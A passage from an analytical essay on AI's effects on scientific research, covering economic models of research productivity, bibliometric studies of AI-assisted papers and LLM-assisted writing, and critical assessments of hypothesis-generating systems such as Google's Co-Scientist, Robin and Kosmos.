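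A similar dispute arose over carbon capture. Agrawal and colleagues describe how scientists at Meta and the Georgia Institute of Technology used 40 million quantum-chemistry simulations to build a model that screens porous crystals for their ability to capture carbon dioxide from the air. Critics said the candidates had trouble binding the gas. A. J. Medford, who worked on the project, replied that the team had aimed to try out better techniques and find new problems, not to identify new materials conclusively. That is a reasonable defence, but it also means candidates should not count as discoveries.

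### Why gains depend on who can use the tool

*AI in Science* puts this kind of instrument into a model of research with four stages: finding a question, finding an idea, generating a design and testing it. Output per scientist is the product of four terms:

α × βA × γ × δ

Here α is the chance that a team finds a question in a given period. The chance that it finds an idea worth pursuing is βA, which grows with the stock of existing ideas, A. The chance that a tested design works is γ, and δ is the number of tests a scientist can run in the period. In a drug search, if one molecule in 1,000 works, γ is 0.001 and the team should expect to run about 1,000 tests before finding one that works. A model that raises γ to 0.01 cuts this to about 100. Agrawal and colleagues see AlphaFold as the main proof that AI can help at the design stage.

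The model assumes that human judgement will remain necessary for about ten years, especially where data are scarce, and leaves open the possibility that machines will acquire it later. It therefore shows what follows if the tool picture is right, but cannot be used as evidence for that picture.

The benefits of AI also depend on skilled users. To account for this, the economists use a model from their *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* (2026), which divides workers into those who know both their field and how to use AI, and those who know only their field. AI is useful for only some research tasks. As it improves, it becomes useful for more of them, but only workers who know how to use it can take advantage.

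A simplified example shows the mechanism. Two institutes each have 100 scientists, who each produce one unit of work a week. A skilled scientist who uses AI on a suitable task produces two. At first, each institute has enough suitable tasks for 20 people. One institute has 10 skilled scientists, who all use AI, so it produces 110 units. The other has 40, but only 20 can find suitable tasks, so it produces 120. AI then improves, and each institute has enough suitable tasks for 40 people. The first still produces 110 units because all its skilled scientists were already using AI, while the second produces 140. In the economists' version, wages also adjust, so a larger supply of skilled people lowers their wage premium and makes it affordable to use them on more tasks.

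It is less clear which skills a laboratory needs. Cavalli (2024) studied hiring after the first AlphaFold appeared in 2018. Hill and Stein report that life-science laboratories responded by hiring computer scientists, but Agrawal and colleagues cite the same study as showing that specialist laboratories hired more biologists to check the predictions. The account by Agrawal and colleagues would fit another point in their chapter, that a task with too few people can hold back all the others. Their example is materials science, where AI draws people into designing materials while the work of making them stays short-staffed.

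### A 100-week project

A hypothetical project takes 100 weeks, with 30 spent on analysis, 50 on laboratory work and 20 on planning, one stage at a time. The tools below change the laboratory work only in the last row.

| Change | Analysis | Planning | Laboratory | Total weeks | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 1 |
| Analysis ten times faster | 3 | 20 | 50 | 73 | 1.37 |
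| Planning ten times faster as well | 3 | 2 | 50 | 55 | 1.82 |
| Analysis and planning take no time | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 2 |
| Both ten times faster, half the experiments | 3 | 2 | 25 | 30 | 3.33 |

If the laboratory work gets no faster, improvements in thinking can't more than double the overall speed. This follows from Amdahl's law in computing: if a share *f* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*) times faster. Here thinking is half the work (*f* = 0.5) and becomes 10 times faster (*s* = 10), so the whole becomes 1.82 times faster. The limit would apply equally to an autonomous agent that did all the analysis and planning, so it doesn't favour the tool picture.

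The four-stage model has no such ceiling. A tenfold rise in γ means ten times the output per scientist even if testing is no faster. The results differ because the 100-week example measures how long one project takes, while the model measures output per scientist. Agrawal and colleagues assume a team large enough to run all the tests it needs within each period, so a better design tool lets a smaller team do the same work. But a higher γ in the model also means fewer tests, which is one way round the limit. If better predictions halved the number of experiments in the project, the total would fall to 30 weeks, as in the last row. Amodei's hopes for biology depend heavily on gains of this kind.

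AlphaFold offers only partial support. Its predictions made one laboratory method available for more proteins, but the number of experimental structures did not fall. Researchers may use the time they save to study harder proteins, so their projects would take as long as before. In drug development, a quicker structure shortens only one part of a process that typically takes 10 to 15 years, most of it taken up by other steps such as animal studies and clinical trials.

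Running experiments side by side would shorten the 50 weeks without reducing their number, but would require more equipment and staff. It works for independent experiments, such as a screen of many compounds, but less well when each result determines the next test. The biologist has to know that her yeast grows without the missing gene before she can look for a second gene that does the same job. She could prepare follow-up experiments in advance, but she would then pay for some that she didn't need.

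The remaining option is to speed up the laboratory work. If robots ran the equipment at night and at weekends, and this cut the 50 weeks to 20, the project would take 25 weeks with the faster analysis and planning, a quarter of the original time. Robots would save the most time where samples sit idle until staff can process them, and the least where the work depends on how fast cells grow.

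## What AI tools have done to scientists' output and choice of topics

Scientists who save time on one project can start another, or take up a question that used to be out of reach, as structural biologists probably did after AlphaFold. Researchers study the effects of AI tools across science by counting papers and citations. Databases hold many millions of both, but researchers can learn little from them about why anyone chose a topic.

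### Sorting 41 million papers

The largest of these studies, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, January 2026), examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It excluded computer science and mathematics, where most work that develops AI methods appears.

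The team trained BERT, an early language model, to identify papers that used AI from their titles and abstracts. They first trained it on examples from eight AI journals and conferences, then used it to find other venues that mostly publish AI research, and retrained it on the longer list. The final classifier flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75 per cent of the total.

Twelve experts then labelled 1,320 papers without seeing the classifier's answers. Three of them judged each paper, and they almost always agreed. Against their labels the classifier had an F1 score of 0.875. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged papers that really use AI, with recall, the share of real AI papers that the classifier flags:

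F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the classifier's precision and recall were both 0.875, one in eight of the papers it flagged would not be an AI paper, and it would miss one in eight AI papers. It wrongly flagged one geology paper partly because of the word "deep", which described uncertainty, not neural networks.

The test score may overstate the classifier's accuracy. At a rate of 0.75 per cent, a random sample of 1,320 papers would include only about ten that used AI, so the test sample was probably richer in AI papers than the literature is. If the classifier wrongly flagged three in every 1,000 papers that did not use AI, the error would be hard to measure in a test of this size but would account for roughly 120,000 of the 310,957 flagged papers.

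### What adopters gain

Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Hao and colleagues estimated that junior scientists who used AI took 7.33 years to become project leaders, against 8.70 for the others, counting the last-named author of a paper as its leader. Papers that used AI had 1.33 fewer authors on average. About two thirds of that difference was in junior scientists, who averaged 1.99 per paper instead of 2.89. This could be because software now does work once given to junior scientists, or because computational projects tend to need fewer people in the first place.

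The threefold ratio is a poor guide to how much AI would raise a particular scientist's output. Hao and colleagues class scientists as adopters if they have published an AI-assisted paper, so people who publish more have more chances to qualify. If every paper had a 1 per cent chance of using AI, a scientist with 30 papers would have a 26 per cent chance of counting as an adopter, and a scientist with three papers a 3 per cent chance. Adopters would then look much more productive even if AI had no effect on their output. Ambitious people in well-funded laboratories may also be quicker to try new methods.

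Hao and colleagues tested for this kind of selection. In supplementary notes to the 2024 preprint of the same title, they compared 11,019 scientists who first used AI in the third year of their careers with 1,926 who had similar records in their first three years but never used it. By the tenth year, the adopters received 24.45 per cent more citations a year than the others and published 9.61 per cent more papers. The researchers present this as confirmation that AI contributes to the advantage, but little of the headline threefold difference in output remains in this comparison.

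Even that tenth may not be entirely due to AI. Matching scientists on early citations and output cannot account for later changes, such as a move to a richer laboratory that also does more computing. When the team compared only people who had published every year for at least ten years, adopters still had 2.41 times as many papers. That check removed short careers from the comparison but did not solve the selection problem. The team acknowledges in the Nature paper that the evidence cannot fully establish causation.

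Most of the evidence also predates LLMs. Hao and colleagues divide their period into a machine-learning era up to 2014, a deep-learning era from 2015 to 2022 and a generative era from 2023, which includes only 4.8 million of the 41.3 million papers. Across the whole period, the most common methods include support vector machines, which sort data into classes, and principal component analysis, which summarises many variables in a few. When they repeated their analysis on the generative-era papers, they found the same pattern, except for careers, which take too long to unfold. Their classifier cannot detect AI use that the title and abstract leave out, such as asking a chatbot to fix some code.

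So the adopters were mostly people who used software for bounded tasks, at Level 1 on King's scale. The study supports the tool picture because these instruments have spread quickly and seem to help the people who use them. A gain of about 10 per cent in papers is plausible for a good instrument. It gives no reason to expect the compressed decades of progress that Amodei forecasts, though his forecast was not about tools like support vector machines.

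### A smaller circle of topics

The Nature paper's most quoted claim is that AI shrinks the range of topics that scientists study by 4.63 per cent. This figure does not come from counting topics. Hao and colleagues used SPECTER 2.0, a language model trained on scientific papers, to turn each title and abstract into 768 numbers. These serve as coordinates, so that papers about similar things lie close together. From each field the team drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others, found the average position *c* of each group, and measured the distance from there to the group's farthest paper:

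knowledge extent = max ‖*p*ᵢ − *c*‖

Here *p*ᵢ is the position of paper *i*. They repeated the draw 1,000 times. The farthest AI paper was typically about 5 per cent closer to the centre than the farthest ordinary paper. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields. This measure is fragile because it relies on one distant paper in each draw, but a second measure also found that AI papers were spread less evenly across the space.

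The 4.63 per cent figure is a difference between AI papers and other papers, though the word "shrinks" makes it sound like a decline over time. AI papers could cover a narrower range of topics while other research carried on as before. Science as a whole narrows only if AI papers displace work on other topics. The career rewards make that plausible, but the figure does not measure it.

Papers that share a method also tend to resemble each other, whatever their topic, because their abstracts share a vocabulary. A thousand papers that mention neural networks would probably look more alike than a thousand biology papers with varied methods, and the same might be true of a thousand papers that mention X-ray crystallography. Comparing AI papers with papers built around another single method would show whether AI is unusual.

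Hao and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the abundance of data. The share of AI papers in a topic had almost no correlation with the topic's funding or citations, but its correlation with data abundance was 0.24 in the machine-learning era, 0.36 in the deep-learning era and 0.43 in the generative era. They measured abundance by how often a topic's titles and abstracts contained words such as "data" and "dataset". Authors who use AI probably write those words more often, so the measure itself may produce part of the correlation. When the team split topics into ten bands by abundance, AI papers covered a narrower range than other papers within every band. This strengthens the evidence for the gap, but it also means that data abundance cannot fully explain it.

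The explanation matters for the tool picture even if the effect is small. People still choose the questions, but a tool that works best on large datasets gives them a reason to choose questions that come with one. Hao and colleagues give the origins of natural phenomena as an example of a neglected topic, because nobody can collect much data about events that happened once. The biologist with her yeast gene is in a similar position if her rival can run a classifier on a million medical images and publish three papers. She can still study the gene, but the tool has changed how her choice of topic affects her career.

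Whether a narrower field is a worse one is less clear. Hao and colleagues compared 252 subfields and found almost no correlation between a subfield's breadth and either its citations or its disruption score, which measures how far later papers cite a study without also citing the work it built on. They infer that breadth does no harm, but the same reasoning implies that narrowness does no harm either, at least on these measures.

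### Lonely crowds

The other collective result concerns engagement, which Hao and colleagues define by looking at all the papers that cite the same study. If five papers cite it, there are ten possible pairs among them, and in each pair the later paper could cite the earlier one. If four of them do, engagement is 40 per cent. In general, for *n* citing papers and *k* citations among them:

engagement = 2*k* / (*n*(*n* − 1))

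Papers that cited the same AI study cited each other 22 per cent less often than papers that cited the same ordinary study. Hao and colleagues call this pattern "lonely crowds", in which many people work on a popular topic but take little notice of one another. They also found that some pairs of papers that do not cite each other are extremely similar, which suggests duplicated work.

A less pessimistic reading is that people cite AI papers the way they cite instruments. A scientist using AlphaFold to study sperm proteins and another using it to study a plant enzyme would both cite the AlphaFold paper but have no reason to cite each other. The study also found that the papers citing an AI study cover 3.46 per cent more ground, on average, than those citing a non-AI study. This favours the instrument reading, since one would expect a tool that serves many subjects to be cited across a wider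 range of work.

The evidence for duplication is also weaker than it looks. The closest pair of papers with no citation between them was 76.51 per cent closer than the closest pair in which one cited the other. But the sample contained about 539 million pairs without a citation and 52 million with one, and the smallest distance in a group ten times larger will usually be smaller even if the two groups are otherwise alike. Typical pairs without a citation were 18 per cent farther apart than typical pairs with one, so most scientists who did not cite each other were probably working on different things.

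### Evidence of broader work

Other researchers have linked AI to unusual work. Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, analysed more than a million journal articles and conference papers from 2004 to 2024. They called a paper creative if it was novel and well cited, and found that AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity. They also distinguished papers that applied an existing AI model from papers that modified one for a particular problem. Applying a model was associated mainly with new combinations of existing knowledge. Modifying one was associated with more new terms, which the researchers treat as a sign of new concepts, and with the highest impact.

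This is compatible with the narrowing that Hao and colleagues report, because a field can fill up with papers that each combine two ideas for the first time but all fall in the same narrow area. It also suggests a limit of AI as an instrument, since off-the-shelf tools seem to be good at connecting concepts that scientists have already named and less good at producing new ones. Selection is a problem here too, because scientists able to modify an AI model may be unusually inventive. Citations, which make up half of the definition of creativity, also reward fashionable topics.

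AI tools do not always narrow the range of topics scientists study, since research shifted towards less familiar proteins after AlphaFold's release. AlphaFold was trained on known structures but predicted unknown ones, so it helped most with proteins that had little data. An AI tool may therefore narrow a field when it needs a large dataset for each new question, and widen it when its existing training data carry over to neglected cases.

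The evidence for the years since ChatGPT is patchy. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) tracks how much terminology papers in each field share. By this measure, diversity stayed flat in physics and mathematics. It fell steadily in computer science, a decline the paper attributes to an existing drift towards deep learning and generative AI. In the health and life sciences, it was already falling and fell considerably faster after 2022. The timing is consistent with an effect of LLMs, but the paper also finds that much of the similarity between papers comes from their format, and LLMs could make abstracts sound alike without narrowing the range of subjects.

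More capable AI might reverse the narrowing of research topics. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes two models by the economist Joshua Gans, in which AI fills in the gaps between things that scientists already know. Moderately capable AI makes it easier to work on familiar topics, so scientists do more incremental research. They turn to more novel questions only when AI passes some level of capability. If Gans is right, the narrowing that Hao and colleagues measured is a result of weak tools and can't be assumed to continue as AI improves. However, the models are theoretical and don't place the threshold on any scale that someone could check.

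### What happened when scientists began writing with LLMs

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) examines what happens when scientists start writing with LLMs. It uses about 2.1 million preprints, which are papers released before peer review, posted on three large archives between January 2018 and June 2024.

The team had to infer who used an LLM. They took abstracts from before 2023, when few people could have had such help, and asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to rewrite them. Word frequencies differed between the originals and the rewrites, and the team flagged newer abstracts that resembled the rewrites. They treated the date of an author's first flagged preprint as the date of adoption. They then compared how many preprints each adopter posted per month before and after that date with the output of similar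 authors who had not adopted. They left out the core AI subfields, which were growing quickly anyway.

The table shows the estimated rise in output after adoption. Kusumegi and colleagues guessed authors' backgrounds from their names and institutions.

| Archive | Main subjects | All adopters | Asian names, institutions in Asia | Caucasian names, institutions in English-speaking countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
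| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computer science | 36.2% | 37.7% | 23.7% |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 52.9% | 89.3% | 40.0% |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 59.8% | 88.9% | 46.2% |

The largest gains went to people for whom writing in English probably takes the most time. Adoption follows a similar pattern. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) estimates that the share of AI-generated sentences in a paper rose by 6.6 percentage points after ChatGPT's release for first authors outside English-speaking countries, and by 4.6 points for those inside them. An LLM used this way is a good tool because it saves scientists time on work that has little to do with the science, which leaves them more time for research.

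The size of the gains is in dispute. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) points out that authors whose output is already rising are more likely to post a paper that the detector flags, and so to count as adopters. In its simulations and placebo tests, this way of identifying adopters yields similar increases even when LLMs have no effect. The percentages in the table therefore cannot be read as the effect of LLMs, though LLMs may still affect output. Kusumegi and colleagues had acknowledged that they could not establish causation and that the date of adoption might depend on productivity.

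Preprints are also easy to post, so a rise in their number might consist of papers that no journal would publish. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) checks this for the social and behavioural sciences by counting journal publications. Authors who began to write with AI published more, and the additional articles were both inside and outside the top 5 per cent of journals. This is reassuring about quality, but the study again infers AI use from the wording of titles and abstracts, so it may share the weakness of the preprint study.

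Kusumegi and colleagues' result about writing quality is probably more important. They scored each manuscript's complexity with an inverted version of Flesch Reading Ease, which combines sentence length with syllables per word. As a rough sign of merit, they recorded whether a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published the preprint by June 2024. More complex papers were more likely to be published if they were written without detectable LLM help, but less likely if they were LLM-assisted. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for the 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, so it is unlikely to be due to how long publication takes.

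Polished prose used to be a sign of a good paper because it took effort, and people who took care over sentences tended to take care over experiments. With an LLM, authors can produce it with little effort. The reversal of the link between polish and quality does not show that LLMs make research worse, because authors with thin results may rely on them most. But editors can no longer use fluent writing as a quick first filter, and Kusumegi and colleagues fear that editors will fall back on the author's reputation and institution, which would cancel some of the benefit to outsiders. The growing number of fluent manuscripts also adds to the burden on peer review.

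Their data on reading suggest that AI search can lead people to less famous papers, contrary to the fear that it sends everyone to the same famous ones. After Microsoft added an LLM to its Bing search engine in February 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing opened books 26.3 per cent more often than expected from the trend among Google users, and they opened newer and less-cited papers. In their own articles, LLM adopters cited slightly less famous work than before, and their references were only about four and a half months younger on average. Reading more widely does not guarantee choosing a wider range of questions, but these shifts suggest that an LLM used for searching may broaden a scientist's view while a classifier that needs a large dataset narrows it.

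### More papers and more progress

In their July 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor describe a "production-progress paradox", in which the number of papers rises while scientific progress stagnates. They note that the number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while every available measure of progress stayed level or declined. When Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s, the scientists rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones, although funding and staff had grown enormously. Matt Clancy found that in 1970 about 90 per cent of the prize-winning papers had appeared in the preceding 20 years, but by 2015 only half had.

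None of these measures is very good. Prize committees may have a longer backlog of worthy work, and the disruption score, which is lower for AI papers than for others, does not class AlphaFold as disruptive. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge such flaws and rest their case on the measures taken together. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists further objections to the claim that research is becoming less productive, among them that ideas are getting cheaper to produce. The paper itself argues that the outputs universities can count most easily are the ones that rise when scientists adopt AI, and that these are the wrong things to count for judging research's value to society.

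Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation is that scientists can read only so much. When papers multiply, readers fall back on work that is already famous, and a strange new idea is more likely to go unnoticed. Authors learn to stay close to what others recognise, and employers who count publications encourage them. Using AI to write more papers would then do little to speed up science, because the delay is in reading them. King's worry about a queue for verification is similar.

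Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends on overproduction being a cause of the slowdown in scientific progress. If progress has slowed because the remaining problems are harder, tools that make each scientist more capable should help. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that explanation, arguing that better instruments keep opening new fields with easy questions of their own. But an AI instrument might open such fields too, which weakens their case considerably. The toll-booth argument is strong against LLMs that draft manuscripts but much weaker against AlphaFold, which removed a delay that was holding biologists up.

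They also give reasons why AI might slow science, whatever caused the slowdown. Machine-learning mistakes have affected more than 600 papers across 30 fields, and other scientists waste time building on the flawed results. Accurate predictions can also lead scientists to keep a wrong theory. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the planets' positions very well by adding small extra circles to their orbits. The Sun-centred model was similarly accurate but offered a simpler explanation, which someone with a good enough predictor might never have felt the need for.

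James Evans, the University of Chicago sociologist who co-wrote the Nature paper, goes further in *After science*, written with Duede. They argue that people are gaining control over nature faster than they are coming to understand it, and may in some cases gain control without any understanding. In the past, most of that control came from curiosity about how nature works. AlphaFold fits their description because it predicts protein structures without explaining how proteins fold. This kind of success is awkward for the tool picture, because scientists could direct the tool well and still not know why its answers are right.

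Evans proposes building AI that gathers new kinds of data instead of getting more out of old data. Hao and colleagues want systems that expand scientists' "sensory and experimental capacity", and the University of Chicago's summary of the study calls for incentives to work in areas where data are scarce. The University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise* suggests choosing what to study by using a model that predicts well to find observations it would have rated unlikely, which scientists can then try to explain.

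If Hao and colleagues are right that data attract AI users, their remedy addresses the cause, since new data would make neglected questions workable. Under the plan to look for surprises, someone would still have to judge which anomalies deserve laboratory time, as with Haldane's accidents. Hao and colleagues cite King's robot Adam and a mobile robot chemist as examples of the experimental capacity they have in mind. These robots would remain instruments as long as people chose which surprises to pursue.

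## AI systems that propose hypotheses for people to test

When an instrument like AlphaFold produces a surprising result, people have to explain it. The best-known co-scientists propose an explanation and suggest how to test it. An autonomous scientist would also choose the question and carry out the test.

GNoME is a borderline case, since its predicted crystals are candidates for someone to make. It still belongs with the instruments, because its developers built it only to predict whether a crystal would be stable. By contrast, a scientist can ask a co-scientist about liver disease one day and bacteria the next, and the system has to work out what kind of answer is suitable.

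### How Google's Co-Scientist arrives at a hypothesis

Google's Co-Scientist is a group of agents that all ran on the same LLM, Gemini 2.0, in the published tests. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, which Nature published in May 2026. A scientist types a research goal in ordinary language. The goal can be a single sentence or a long document with hundreds of papers attached, and can include constraints such as which experimental techniques to use. The software turns the goal into criteria for judging ideas, and a Supervisor agent divides the work among the other agents.

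The Generation agent searches the web for relevant papers and writes the first hypotheses, sometimes by simulating a debate between experts and refining the idea that emerges. The Reflection agent discards obviously flawed hypotheses, then checks the rest against the literature and examines their assumptions. Search greatly improved its judgments of novelty. It rated already published ideas 6.14 out of 10 for novelty without search and 2.38 with it. Search did much less to help it tell right answers from wrong ones. On GPQA, a benchmark of hard science questions, the agent's score on this task rose from 0.643 to 0.651, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

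The Ranking agent then runs a tournament. It compares two hypotheses at a time, picks a winner and updates both ratings by the Elo system used in chess, with each new hypothesis starting at 1200. In the usual form of Elo, the chance that a hypothesis rated *A* beats one rated *B* is:

1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400))

A hypothesis rated 1400 should therefore beat a new one about three times in four. The Proximity agent groups similar ideas, which helps to remove duplicates and to set up matches between similar hypotheses. The Evolution agent writes new hypotheses by combining, simplifying or departing from the top-ranked ones. These new hypotheses have to win their own matches, so a bad revision does not replace a good original.

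Finally, the Meta-review agent collects recurring criticisms and adds them to the other agents' instructions for the next round. At the end of the run, it writes an overview of the leading ideas, which the scientist receives with the ranked list. In the leukaemia study, a clinician spent less than an hour writing the goal and about three hours choosing from the list.

Across 203 research goals, the ratings rose as the system kept working. But they are the system's own judgements of which argument is better, so they are weak evidence that the later hypotheses were more often true. The experts who had set 11 of the goals also ranked Co-Scientist's output against that of three general-purpose LLMs, without knowing which was which. Co-Scientist had the best average rank of the four, 2.36 on a scale where 1 is best and 4 is worst, but systems ranked at random would average 2.5.

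### Leukaemia drugs and liver scarring

The main laboratory test was of drug repurposing for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Drug repurposing means finding a new use for an existing drug whose safety doctors already know something about. Co-Scientist worked from a list of 2,300 approved drugs. Oncologists chose five of its 30 top-ranked candidates, and three of these inhibited leukaemia cells grown in the laboratory.

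The strongest drug, binimetinib, halved cell growth at concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar (billionths of a mole per litre). Doctors had already tried it for this disease in a clinical trial, where it had limited effect in patients who had already had many treatments. The new part of Co-Scientist's proposal was to give it at the start of treatment.

In a harder version of the task, the system had to propose drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence that they worked against the disease, and it received no expert feedback while it worked. Experts picked three drugs from its list. Two had little effect, and one, KIRA6, inhibited the cells' growth. The table shows how much KIRA6 it took to halve growth in each type of cell.

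| Cell line | Type | KIRA6 needed to halve growth (nanomolar) |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a | Leukaemia | 10 |
| NOMO-1 | Leukaemia | 144 |
| TK6 | Non-cancerous control | 180 |
| HL-60 | Leukaemia | 870 |
| MOLM-13 | Leukaemia | 1,750 |

A useful cancer drug has to harm cancer cells at doses that spare other cells. Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold difference in sensitivity between the KG-1a leukaemia line and the control cells, and suggest that KIRA6 may work best against the more primitive, stem-like forms of the disease. But the control cells were more sensitive to KIRA6 than two of the four leukaemia lines were, so a dose high enough for those two would harm the control cells more. Co-Scientist itself rated the idea as only moderately novel, since other researchers had already explored the same target in this disease.

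The system also proposed seven combinations of two or three drugs. Combinations are a natural use for it, because 2,300 drugs can form more than 2.6 million pairs, far too many to test. Two drugs are synergistic if they do more together than their separate effects predict. For pairs, the researchers measured this with the combination index:

CI = *d*₁/*D*₁ + *d*₂/*D*₂

*D*₁ and *D*₂ are the doses at which each drug alone has a given effect, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the doses that produce the same effect together. If the drugs need 10 and 20 units alone but 3 and 6 in combination, the index is 3/10 + 6/20 = 0.6. An index below 1 counts as synergy. Five of the seven combinations were synergistic in one leukaemia cell line and three in another, but only two were synergistic in both.

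In a separate study of liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, experts chose three of the biological targets that Co-Scientist had suggested. Drugs against two of them reduced scarring in organoids, small three-dimensional models of the liver grown from human cells. One of these drugs, vorinostat, is already approved to treat cancer. Co-Scientist also proposed an explanation of how DNA moves between bacteria that matched an unpublished finding by an Imperial College group, although how much credit it deserves is disputed.

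Zhang (2026), in *AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化*, an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, describes a more surprising proposal. The company Dewpoint Therapeutics was looking for ways to break up condensates, droplet-like clusters of molecules in cells. Co-Scientist proposed sticking them together instead, so that cells might no longer be able to read the DNA of MYC, a gene involved in many cancers. The researchers found the idea attractive in concept, but Zhang reports no experiment testing it.

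According to *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), the leukaemia work justifies the claim that the candidates "received in vitro support in expert-guided settings", meaning in cells outside the body and with experts guiding the work. The expert guidance matters as much as the in vitro setting. Three successes out of five is a result for Co-Scientist and the oncologists together, because the paper gives no results for the 25 candidates the oncologists passed over.

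### Robin and a candidate for macular degeneration

Robin, built by the San Francisco research organisation FutureHouse, also analyses experimental results and uses them to propose what to test next. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) introduced it in a preprint, *Robin*. A revised version appeared in Nature on the same day as the Co-Scientist paper.

The team gave Robin the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which is a leading cause of irreversible sight loss in developed countries. Robin reviewed 151 papers and suggested ten mechanisms that might cause the disease, each with a laboratory test. An LLM ranked the mechanisms by comparing them in pairs. The top-ranked mechanism involved the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells that supports the eye's light-sensitive cells and clears away their debris. If these cells took up debris better, the disease might progress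 more slowly. Robin then reviewed about 400 more papers, and proposed and ranked 30 existing compounds that might improve this uptake.

The researchers selected the top five candidates and grew the cells. Robin had suggested feeding the cells fragments of the eye's light-sensitive cells, but the researchers used fluorescent *E. coli* beads because those were available. They uploaded the measurements and specified the type of analysis, and Robin's data-analysis agent, Finch, wrote and ran the code. The compound Y-27632 made the cells take up more beads.

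Robin recommended an experiment to measure which genes the compound switched on. The researchers ran it, and Finch found a threefold rise in the activity of *ABCA1*, a gene that helps cells get rid of fats. Robin also proposed a second round of drugs. The researchers tested ten, and the best was ripasudil, a drug that blocks the same enzyme as Y-27632 and is already used in Japan to treat glaucoma.

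The effect of ripasudil is real in these tests, but smaller than first announced. In the preprint, Finch's analysis showed a 7.5-fold increase in uptake and a human analysis showed a 1.75-fold increase. Ghareeb and colleagues describe the two analyses as similar except for a background correction that made little difference, so they leave the gap unexplained. DeepLearning.AI's *put the lab in the loop* later gave much closer figures, 1.89-fold for Robin and 1.75-fold for the human analysis. Ghareeb and colleagues also call ripasudil the most potent of the compounds tested, but they used it at 100 micromolar and Y-27632 at 20. Ripasudil's larger effect may be due to its fivefold higher concentration, and they acknowledge that a proper comparison needs more doses.

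The Nature version has stronger evidence. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), a post that FutureHouse updated in 2026, reports that this version includes tests in primary human retinal cells as well as the original laboratory cell line. It also reports a second candidate, KL001, an experimental drug that affects the cells' daily rhythm. *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next* (Thakur, 2026) reports that ripasudil raised *ABCA1* activity, as a related drug did, which suggests that the two work in a similar way. But the researchers have not tested either candidate on patients with the disease, and a drug that makes cells swallow more beads in a dish may not preserve sight.

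Robin's proposal of ripasudil is also modest evidence of originality. Other researchers had suggested drugs of its type for the "wet" form of the disease, and Robin's literature search had found one paper showing that Y-27632 helps weak retinal cells clear debris. Robin combined these findings, much as Swanson linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome, and Ghareeb and colleagues say nobody had proposed ripasudil for the dry form. The team told The Scientist (*An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*) that the idea was not yet a "move-37" moment, a reference to a 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that no expert had expected.

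FutureHouse describes Robin's role more broadly than the evidence supports. Rodriques and colleagues call the intellectual framework "entirely AI-driven". The preprint's abstract credits Robin with all the "experimental plans", whereas the Nature abstract, which Marginal Revolution reproduced in *Robin (it's happening)* (2026), credits it with "experimental directions". The later wording is more accurate, because Robin outlines experiments but does not write protocols that someone could follow exactly. King makes the same complaint about AI-written protocols in general, and Zhang reports that he compares using them to an inexperienced cook following a soufflé recipe. Robin's agents also called their tools in nearly the same order every time, so the team replaced that part of the system with a fixed sequence. People therefore set the order of the research steps, at least in the released version.

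### Kosmos and the overlooked column

Edison Scientific, which shares several researchers with FutureHouse, built Kosmos. The system works only with existing data, so no one has to run an experiment before it can continue. A scientist supplies an objective and a dataset, and a run lasts up to 12 hours. In each cycle, Kosmos starts up to ten tasks to analyse the data or search the literature. It stores summaries of the results in a shared record, called a world model, which it uses to choose the next tasks. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, report that an average run writes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. A run ends with three or four reports in which every statement cites a paper or the code behind it.

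To measure accuracy, the team asked scientists to check 102 statements from three reports by doing their own analysis or searching the literature. The scientists could not see Kosmos's supporting evidence. They confirmed 79.4 per cent of the statements. The counts below correspond to the published percentages for each type of statement.

| Type of statement | Confirmed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
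| Claim from the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |

Interpretation was the weakest part of Kosmos's reports, although it is the part that adds claims not already in a table or a paper. In a study of heart scarring, Kosmos was told which statistical packages to use and found 32 proteins that seemed to influence scarring, 31 of which matched a human analysis. It then suggested that a genetic variant acted by disrupting a particular binding site, but current databases show no such site at that position.

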